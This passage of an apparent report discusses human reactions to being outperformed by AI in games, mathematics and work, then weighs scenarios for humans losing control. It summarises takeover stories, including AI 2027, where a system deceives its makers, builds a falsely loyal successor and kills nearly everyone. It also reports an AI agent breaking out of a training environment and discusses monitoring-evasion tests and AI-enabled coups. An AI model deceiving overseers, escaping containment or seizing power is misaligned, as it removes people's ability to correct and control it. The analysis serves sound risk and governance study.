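A few experiments have tested reactions like these. In *Monetary-Incentive Competition Between Humans and Robots* (2019), Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues had people compete against a robot arm for cash. In each round, the person and the robot each counted how often the letter G appeared in a string of characters and dropped a block into the matching bin. A lottery then decided who won the prize, with better odds for the higher scorer. When the robot did better, people rated themselves as less competent, liked the robot less and made slightly less effort.

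The experiment puts participants in the position of Nozick's villager, but at a task that hardly anyone takes pride in. The drop in effort is harder to interpret than the drop in confidence, because a better robot also lowered participants' chances of winning the prize, so someone who cared only about the money might have slowed down too.

Losing to a machine seems to hurt people's self-worth less than losing to another person. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked people whether they would rather see workers replaced by other workers or by robots. Most people preferred human replacements for other people's jobs, but the preference reversed when they imagined losing their own. A human replacement threatened their self-worth more, probably because people measure themselves mainly against other people. They did, however,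 see a robot as a greater threat to their economic future.

That counts against Anders, though it may hold only if machines seem alien. People might be more likely to compare themselves with a machine that talks, jokes and signs its work.

AI can also affect people's motivation when it helps them with their work. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. People who used AI for one task did it better, but they did no better on the next task, which they had to do alone. They also found it less interesting and more boring. This need not mean that they felt inferior, because losing help can make a task more tedious. The experiments also measured moods only over a short session, so the results may not hold over a career.

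### Chess and Go

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his generation, four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there would still be an entity that nobody could defeat. He had also been in a dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring, but it was the one he emphasised.

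Most professionals kept playing, and so did the public. Chess.com, the largest site for online chess, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat the world champion. Many had joined during the pandemic or after watching the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, and many accounts are surely idle. Nobody can say how popular chess would be without strong programs. But the belief that people would lose interest in a game once a machine had mastered it has proved wrong.

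The machines made little difference to the standing of ordinary club players, who had always known that thousands of people could beat them. Lee had far more to lose, because he was one of the few people who could realistically aim to be the best in the world. After 2016, being the best human player no longer meant being the best in the world.

Professional Go players also made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, according to *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The study examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning compared with the moves the program would have chosen. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in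 the same position, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good decisions.

The study compares periods, so it can't fully separate the effect of the programs from other changes in professional Go. Players may also have memorised some of the programs' common openings without understanding them. A chess experiment tested more directly whether people can learn a machine's ideas. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, for internal patterns that guided its choice of plan. They kept the patterns that seemed new to human chess and that another AI system could learn from examples.

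Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's own solutions, and solved new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. The sample is very small, and some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. Still, the result suggests that very strong human players can learn some of the patterns in a superhuman program's play.

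The grandmasters became better players but remained far weaker than any good program. This did them little harm, because their rank and income depend on playing other humans. Human chess has kept its champions largely because tournament organisers keep programs out, including by forbidding players to consult one during a game.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians have no such rule, since a person or a machine can be the first to prove a theorem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the field's most famous problems. In response, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports. He called human mathematicians "forevermore dethroned". Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Ken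 Ono, who had left his university for an AI company, told about 150 students and researchers at Berkeley that their profession might not exist by the time they graduated. Many of them were angry, and they interrupted him with questions on every slide.

Aaronson's remark describes both a loss of rank, in being dethroned, and the loss of a way to contribute, in no longer being needed. He could have lost his rank and still been needed. The second-best mathematician in the world still proves things that the best hasn't got round to, but a machine that gets round to everything leaves less for others to do.

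On 11 September, Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but described solving them as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem reliably brought new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified for years until they could go into a textbook. Supervisors set students problems largely to develop their skills. If machines produce answers faster than anyone can digest them, the medallists argued, mathematicians may stop gaining understanding from new solutions, and the process by which each generation teaches the next could break down.

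Many mathematicians thought of understanding as the point of their subject long before machines overtook them at solving problems, so it would be unfair to accuse them of playing down problem-solving only once they were no longer the best at it. But not everyone shared their view. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want to understand and value solving problems as a means to that. He worried that the declaration implied that "a large fraction of mathematicians", including him, had the wrong temperament.

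Where someone falls on Gowers's spectrum probably affects how much they have lost. A person who wants to understand why a theorem is true can be delighted that a machine has proved it. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Matt Baker writes that he has used AI to understand ideas that interest him, and he also lists proofs, software and midterm exams among its uses. Someone who wanted to solve the problem themselves can't get that from a machine's solution. Gowers's group in Cambridge tried for years to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and he was disappointed when language models learned to do it without the group's insights.

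Some replies to the declaration were less sympathetic. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes one by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He accepted that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to whoever first solves a hard problem, but compared the change to what happened with finding longitude at sea, which once brought great rewards and which nobody now regrets leaving to satellites. The comparison fits sailors, who only wanted to know where they were, better than it fits people who liked working it out.

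In the other reply, the researcher Levent Doğan agreed that understanding matters more than results, but said that universities have never hired people that way and instead count papers and citations. If he is right, the loss of status is partly the profession's own doing, because it tied esteem to the part of the work that machines turned out to do well. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want to replace an "ownership culture", built on being first and on publication lists, with one that values judgment, vision and clear explanation. They would rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring.

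### Who gets the credit

If esteem goes to whoever makes a discovery, it matters who counts as its author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, says that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans" and that nobody should assign them to automated systems. Most publishers already refuse to list AI tools as authors, on the grounds that a tool can't take responsibility for a paper. But according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the technical paper on Erdős's unit distance problem lists a single author, "OpenAI". When the blog named the staff who had prompted the model and checked the proof, an OpenAI researcher objected that the result was the whole company's achievement.

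Gowers thinks authorship should in principle be open to AI. Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really* quotes his example of a future system that reads the literature by itself and solves many of the problems it finds. The mathematician Michael Harris, who helped draft the Leiden Declaration, answered in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that human authorship is a political position. He doesn't claim to derive it from an abstract idea of what an author is.

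Separating responsibility from admiration makes the dispute easier to follow. For now, a person or a company has to answer for mistakes in a paper, but that doesn't mean the person deserves admiration for the idea. A mathematician who signs a proof that a machine found may satisfy every publisher's rules and still know that she didn't find it. Reserving authorship for humans therefore protects their careers better than their self-esteem. When a company signs, the admiration goes to the machine's owner, and many mathematicians seem to resent that more than the machine itself.

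Conference organisers have faced a more practical version of the problem. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. For 2027, STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warned that people could now generate papers on important problems without understanding the problem, the field or why it is studied. Under the new rules, an author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose it. All listed authors must be human.

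The most telling rule requires each paper to have a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of its authors explains it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The rules let authors use a machine to find a theorem but, much like a chess tournament's rules, reserve one part of the contest for people. They didn't discourage many authors. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and the public list shows 1,665.

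Students at the California Institute of Technology arrived at a similar idea after a public quarrel. They had planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to work on unsolved problems, with Anthropic and OpenAI each providing a million dollars' worth of computing. Thousands of people signed an open letter against it, partly because they feared that AI companies would take the credit for talented students' work, while about 2,000 people applied to take part or to judge. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports, the two sides then agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead, such as one whose proof takes up more than 250 pages of a 1963 journal. Both companies dropped out. Teams would get 40 hours, and some would spend another two months writing up their work with mentors.

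A better proof of a known theorem helps only if people can follow it, so human understanding is part of the goal of mathematics. This doesn't guarantee people a role, since AI may become better than people at both doing and explaining mathematics. Students would still have to understand it themselves.

### What work provides besides pay

Mathematicians are unusual in having chosen their work largely for love. In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász complains that his colleagues confuse the purpose of research with their understandable fear for their jobs. But for most other workers, too, a job provides more than money, and losing it can hurt in ways that a payment wouldn't repair.

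The classic evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village where almost everyone depended on a textile factory that closed in 1929 and 1930. In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (1933) reported that the villagers had become apathetic, though they had expected them to use their free time or perhaps rebel. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free. Men walked more slowly, and many could hardly remember doing anything when researchers asked them to record their day. Women's days stayed structured because they still had households to run.

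Marie Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, contact with others outside the family, a share in a common purpose, a social position and something to do. The experience of the women of Marienthal suggests that unpaid work can supply some of these. However, we can't tell from Marienthal how people would fare after AI if they had a generous income, because the villagers were also very short of money and many were running out of benefits.

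Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, used German survey data to follow people who were unemployed until they reached retirement. On retiring, they became considerably more satisfied with their lives, although their days hardly changed. People who retired from a job showed no such rise. Retirement probably relieved the unemployed of the shame of not working, because society expects people of working age to work but doesn't expect it of pensioners. If machines did most of the work, that expectation might fade, and much of the shame with it. It would probably fade slowly, and the first people to lose their jobs would suffer most, since their neighbours would still be going out to work.

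The company of colleagues would be harder to replace. Bieber and Unruh list what good colleagues give one another: solidarity, recognition, emotional support, appreciation, shared experience and shared achievement. A colleague's praise means more than a stranger's because the colleague knows how hard the job was. Florists who design an arrangement together also share its ups and downs in a way they wouldn't if each made half of it. Society benefits too, because people learn at work to compromise and to get on with those they wouldn't have chosen as friends.

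Other philosophers have argued that a robot can be a good colleague. Bieber and Unruh think an AI system can at best provide some of the goods of having a colleague, because it lacks an inner life, robust autonomy and equal moral and political status. A system with all three would weaken their case. Their other worry would apply even to such a system. A programmer who asks an AI system for help may stop asking the person at the next desk, and then both lose something even if nobody loses a job. Bieber and Unruh propose that employers give strict priority to relationships among human colleagues.

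The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to have too much meaning in their lives. In Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), he predicts "a kind of exhaustion" and says AI has made him work much harder. That is believable for someone with plenty of projects and an audience waiting for them, but it is little evidence about people whose projects came from an employer.

### How far games are a guide to paid work

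John Maynard Keynes hoped in 1930 that people with no need to work would learn to enjoy themselves. *Work, Play, Reality*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, considers whether friendship, travel, art and games might make up for lost opportunities to achieve something, and warns that widespread job displacement would bring inequalities of status and a loss of skills. Chess seems to support Keynes, since millions of people enjoy trying to get better at it even though a phone can beat any of them.

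But games have a different purpose from most jobs. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. For the same reason, she has no need for a machine to play for her, even if it plays perfectly. A patient, however, wants to get well. If a machine diagnoses illnesses better than her doctor, she has reason to prefer the machine, even if the doctor finds the work more interesting without it.

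Games can also exclude machines with little harm, because nobody is worse off if a tournament doesn't feature the best possible chess. If hospitals excluded them, more patients would die. A government could still reserve some jobs for people, as with the "nostalgic jobs" that might keep wages up, but a reserved job may not give its holder much self-respect. A clerk who copies out forms that a machine has already completed knows that the job exists for his benefit. Some reserved jobs would still involve a real task, such as judging in a community that truly wants a human to pass sentence.

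Chess and Go are good evidence that people can keep enjoying a skill, improving at it and admiring one another for it after machines have surpassed them all. That should reassure people who sing in choirs, and perhaps mathematicians who like a problem for its own sake. At 11, Gowers tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered some patterns in the differences between powers that helped him years later. A machine's proof would not have spoiled that. For a nurse or an engineer, whose pride comes largely from being useful, Marienthal is a better guide, with the important difference that its people had lost their income as well as their work.

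## How the transition could unfold

Chess players have had almost thirty years to get used to machines that outperform them, and mathematicians have had less than a year. If machines also overtake people at most other work, the order in which people lose their wages and their control of the government may matter as much as how much they lose. People who lose their wages first can still vote themselves an income, but if they have already lost control of the government, they will depend on someone else to give them one.

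Events could take at least five routes, and could switch from one to another along the way.

| Route | What people lose first | What may follow | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by AI systems | Political control | Wealth, and possibly their lives | Very little, once machines can maintain themselves |
| Slow replacement | Wages | Status, then influence over government | Taxes, shared ownership and new laws, while votes still count |
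| Seizure of power by a few people using AI | Political control, to other people | Wealth, if the new rulers want it | Revolt, foreign pressure or a split among the rulers |
| Deliberate handover to trusted machines | Political control, one area at a time | Skills, then the ability to take control back | Dismissing the machines, if people can still do the work |
| Continued human control with limits on capability | Their lead at many tasks | Some wages and professional status | Tighter limits, as long as every developer obeys them |

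All five scenarios involve machines that outperform people at many tasks, though a few people could seize power with machines that were merely obedient and capable enough to help. None would change anyone's moral status, because moral status doesn't depend on who is in charge.

### Losing control for good

The worst outcome short of extinction is *permanent disempowerment*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines this as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and any realistic way of regaining it. Unlike extinction, it could leave people numerous, healthy and rich.

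Losing control can be terrible even if people later regain it. Norway lost control of its government to Germany in 1940 and regained it in 1945. While a loss is still going on, it is hard to tell whether it is permanent, because not having recovered yet doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment therefore has to explain both how people would lose control and what would stop them from regaining it.

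If $Q$ is the chance that people who lose control would regain it, then

$$P(\text{permanent loss}) = P(\text{loss}) \times (1-Q)$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance that people lose control at some point. The risk of permanent disempowerment is 3% if they would then have a 90% chance of regaining control, but 15% if they would have only a 50% chance. Preserving the ability to regain control can therefore reduce the risk as much as preventing its loss can.

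### A sudden takeover by AI systems

The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research. In March 2027 it has a system that programs better than any human, and by September it has one that does AI research better than any human. About 300,000 copies of this second system work at roughly fifty times human speed. The company then finds evidence that the system has been deceiving its makers, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes this as a decision point after which humans may or may not go extinct.

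In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee carries on because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The system designs a successor that appears loyal but serves the system's aims. The successor advises the government, runs research and helps to build a robot economy. People lose their jobs, but the machines manage the change so well that few object. In 2030, when the machines no longer need people, they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

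The killing is sudden, but the loss of control that makes it possible takes more than two years, as officials willingly hand over one responsibility after another to machines. By the time people are in danger, they can no longer switch the machines off. Until then, wages, prices and public services would have given citizens little reason for alarm.

In the other ending, the committee slows down and switches to systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and prospers, but a small group controls the superintelligence, so even this better outcome depends on that group's restraint.

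A long scenario is less likely than any one of its steps. If it needed ten things to happen, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole scenario would have about an 11% chance. A takeover could still be likely, because different events could lead to one. The most important claim in *AI 2027* is that AI would speed up AI research.

Its authors have also changed their dates. Their new model, published at the end of 2025, put full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier one, largely because they expected less help from AI before that point. In 2026 they moved their estimates partly back.

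### Slow replacement

In slow replacement, people lose influence without anyone seizing power, because institutions stop needing them. Critch and Tsimerman describe an extreme version that ends in unintended human extinction. In their scenario, machines take over business correspondence, then household chores and most jobs. Many people come to think of their robots as friends, and some countries give robots legal rights. AI advisers do so well that politicians promise to follow their advice, and later some AI systems run for office.

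By 2030 in this story, robots are the main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of voters. Some countries ban the ownership of very intelligent robots as a form of slavery, so people there also lose the income from owning them. Landowners then find that solar panels pay better than crops. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and most starve.

In this story, people lose their wages first, then much of their property, then their political majority and finally their food. Giving machines votes does the most to prevent a recovery. Until then, only humans can vote, and they could tax the robots' owners or protect farmland. A country could refuse to give machines votes, but its voters might still lose influence in the less visible ways that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

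The dates for robots look too early, and the story leaves out the resistance hungry voters would put up. It is more useful as a list of decisions that a country should be slow to make, because each would be hard to reverse.

### Seizure of power by a few people

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in Moscow, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. The plotters had the formal authority to give orders but couldn't make enough people obey them.

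*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If machines could fight, watch the population and run the ministries, a leader would no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials. Human soldiers each decide whether to obey, and are more likely to refuse if they think others might. But thousands of drones running the same software would all obey whoever controlled their instructions.

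Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. A head of state or a company's chief executive could deploy AI workers that were openly loyal to them alone. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that others then used, and those systems might pass it on to the AI they helped develop. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems for planning strategy, designing weapons or breaking into computers. A company only a few months ahead might have such an advantage if AI was improving quickly.

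On this route, citizens become politically subordinate to other people, though their standard of living may hardly change at first. The rulers would decide whether it lasted, since they would no longer need anyone's taxes or labour. The machines used in the coup would also make it harder to reverse. Dictatorships have often ended when the army changed sides or the ruler's allies fell out, but automated forces would be less likely to change sides, and an ageing ruler could order them to obey a chosen heir.

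Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and independent auditors to search it for hidden loyalties. They also want access to the strongest systems spread across several institutions, so that no single person could direct them all. These measures would be far easier to introduce before a government automated its army than afterwards.

Automation could also remove human hesitation from conflicts between countries. In another story by Critch and Tsimerman, nobody seizes power, but leaders try to look tough in negotiations by programming their drone fleets to attack if a rival crosses a certain line. One attack sets off another, with no soldier in a position to refuse an order, and the war escalates too fast for the people who wrote the rules to control.

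### Deliberate handover

People could also give machines authority deliberately because they trusted them to use it well. Unlike slow replacement, a deliberate handover has a date and terms, so a parliament could first hand over decisions that are easy to reverse and require a new vote every few years on whether to continue.

The main danger is that a government could trust an untrustworthy machine. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, the officials also believed the machine they relied on was trustworthy. Suppose 90% of the machines a government might choose are trustworthy and all of these pass its tests, but half of the untrustworthy ones pass too. A pass then raises the government's confidence that its machine is trustworthy only from 90% to about 95%. The test would be even less informative if the machine were clever enough to recognise it.

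In their November 2026 essay, Altman and Brockman warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal, 2026).

Handing over AI research would have the widest consequences, because whoever designs the next systems also influences their goals. In October 2025, OpenAI aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, later described AI doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside human researchers by that date. They also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary. It isn't clear whether technical difficulties or worries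 about society explain the change.

### Human control with limits on capability

In their essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

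Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because caution puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. After an AI agent broke out of an isolated training environment in September, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models, which it says had "a real competitive cost".

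Any limit needs a way to measure capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over $N$ words

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2, and lower is better. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

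Four days after the essay, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the trend in the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He said he was eager to work on shared measures, and that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he pointed out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward to solve problems and write code.

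Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, including their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule that banned any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

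A low loss shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a safety limit requires evidence that the model does not exceed that level. Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining could push companies towards smaller models trained with much more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already made a similar criticism in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though they are almost three years apart. Companies also use different test data and divide text into units differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz still thought the measure highly useful and urged other companies to publish their figures.

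A fixed limit on the computing power used in training would still permit more capable models every year, because better methods are achieving more with the same hardware. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, according to Faisal, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

Kaplan would replace a single limit with three measurements: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside each company would check the results. This would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but governments or the companies would still have to enforce it. Dario Amodei has separately proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. In late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining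 of its next model by six weeks.

Successful limits would prevent machines from gaining political power over people, but they wouldn't restore people's lead in mathematics or protect everyone's wages. Existing systems could keep spreading through the economy for years without crossing any new threshold. People could still fall under the control of whoever ran the permitted systems. This route leaves the most room to correct mistakes, provided no company or country breaks the agreement.

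### Why speed matters

People can adapt to a loss of earning power by changing jobs, acquiring property or changing the law, but all of these take time. Retraining as a nurse takes about three years, so the effort is worthwhile if machines take over nursing in twenty years but mostly wasted if they take over in two.

Property takes even longer to build up. A worker who saves a tenth of her pay and earns 5% a year on it has a little over half a year's pay after five years and about six and a half years' pay after thirty. A slow transition would give many workers time to acquire a modest amount of property, but in a fast one they would lose their wages while owning little more than they do today.

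Suppose a law takes three years to draft, pass and enforce. If the number of AI workers doubles every year, there will be eight times as many when the law takes effect as when legislators began. If the number doubles every three months, there will be about 4,000 times as many, and the law may have been designed for a very different economy.

These adjustments matter for control because each gives people bargaining power. Citizens who own shares, hold jobs and have enforceable rights can resist a government or company that tries to ignore them. If AI systems or a small group gained control first, people would have to ask for these things without that bargaining power.

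Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and how well developers, governments and other institutions can understand and restrain it. Nobody has a common scale for the two, so the gap can't be measured. The idea still helps explain why slowing AI down isn't enough by itself. Ten extra years would achieve little if governments spent them automating their ministries without training anyone to oversee the machines.

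A fast transition may also come without unemployment rising first. A company could use its best systems mainly for its own research, as the company in *AI 2027* does, while everyone else kept their jobs. Low unemployment in late 2026 is therefore better evidence that machines are not rapidly replacing workers than that a sudden takeover is unlikely.

### How soon

Late-2026 forecasts differ widely, partly because they are about different events. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a Toronto lecture in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).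 He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it.

An OpenAI board member put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). If the risk stayed at that level each year, it would be about 27% over three years.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His forecast is about AI's abilities, not whether it will take over. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, although a proof is much easier to check than most research results.

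The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. He thought full automation was as likely to come after 2040 as before it. On his forecast, workers would probably have more than a decade to save, and legislators would have several elections in which to act. But a 20% chance of having only two years is enough to justify preparing for it.

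Much of the disagreement is about whether AI is already speeding up its own development, and Google DeepMind has given conflicting answers. In October 2026 it found no significant acceleration. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, was calling AI's help a major factor in the company's progress.

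Both statements could be true. If the next improvement takes 20% more work than the last, and AI makes researchers 20% more productive, progress continues at the same pace but would have slowed without AI. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The explosion to which Erdil gives a 20% chance would require AI's contribution to grow faster than the difficulty of the research, and neither statement establishes that it does.
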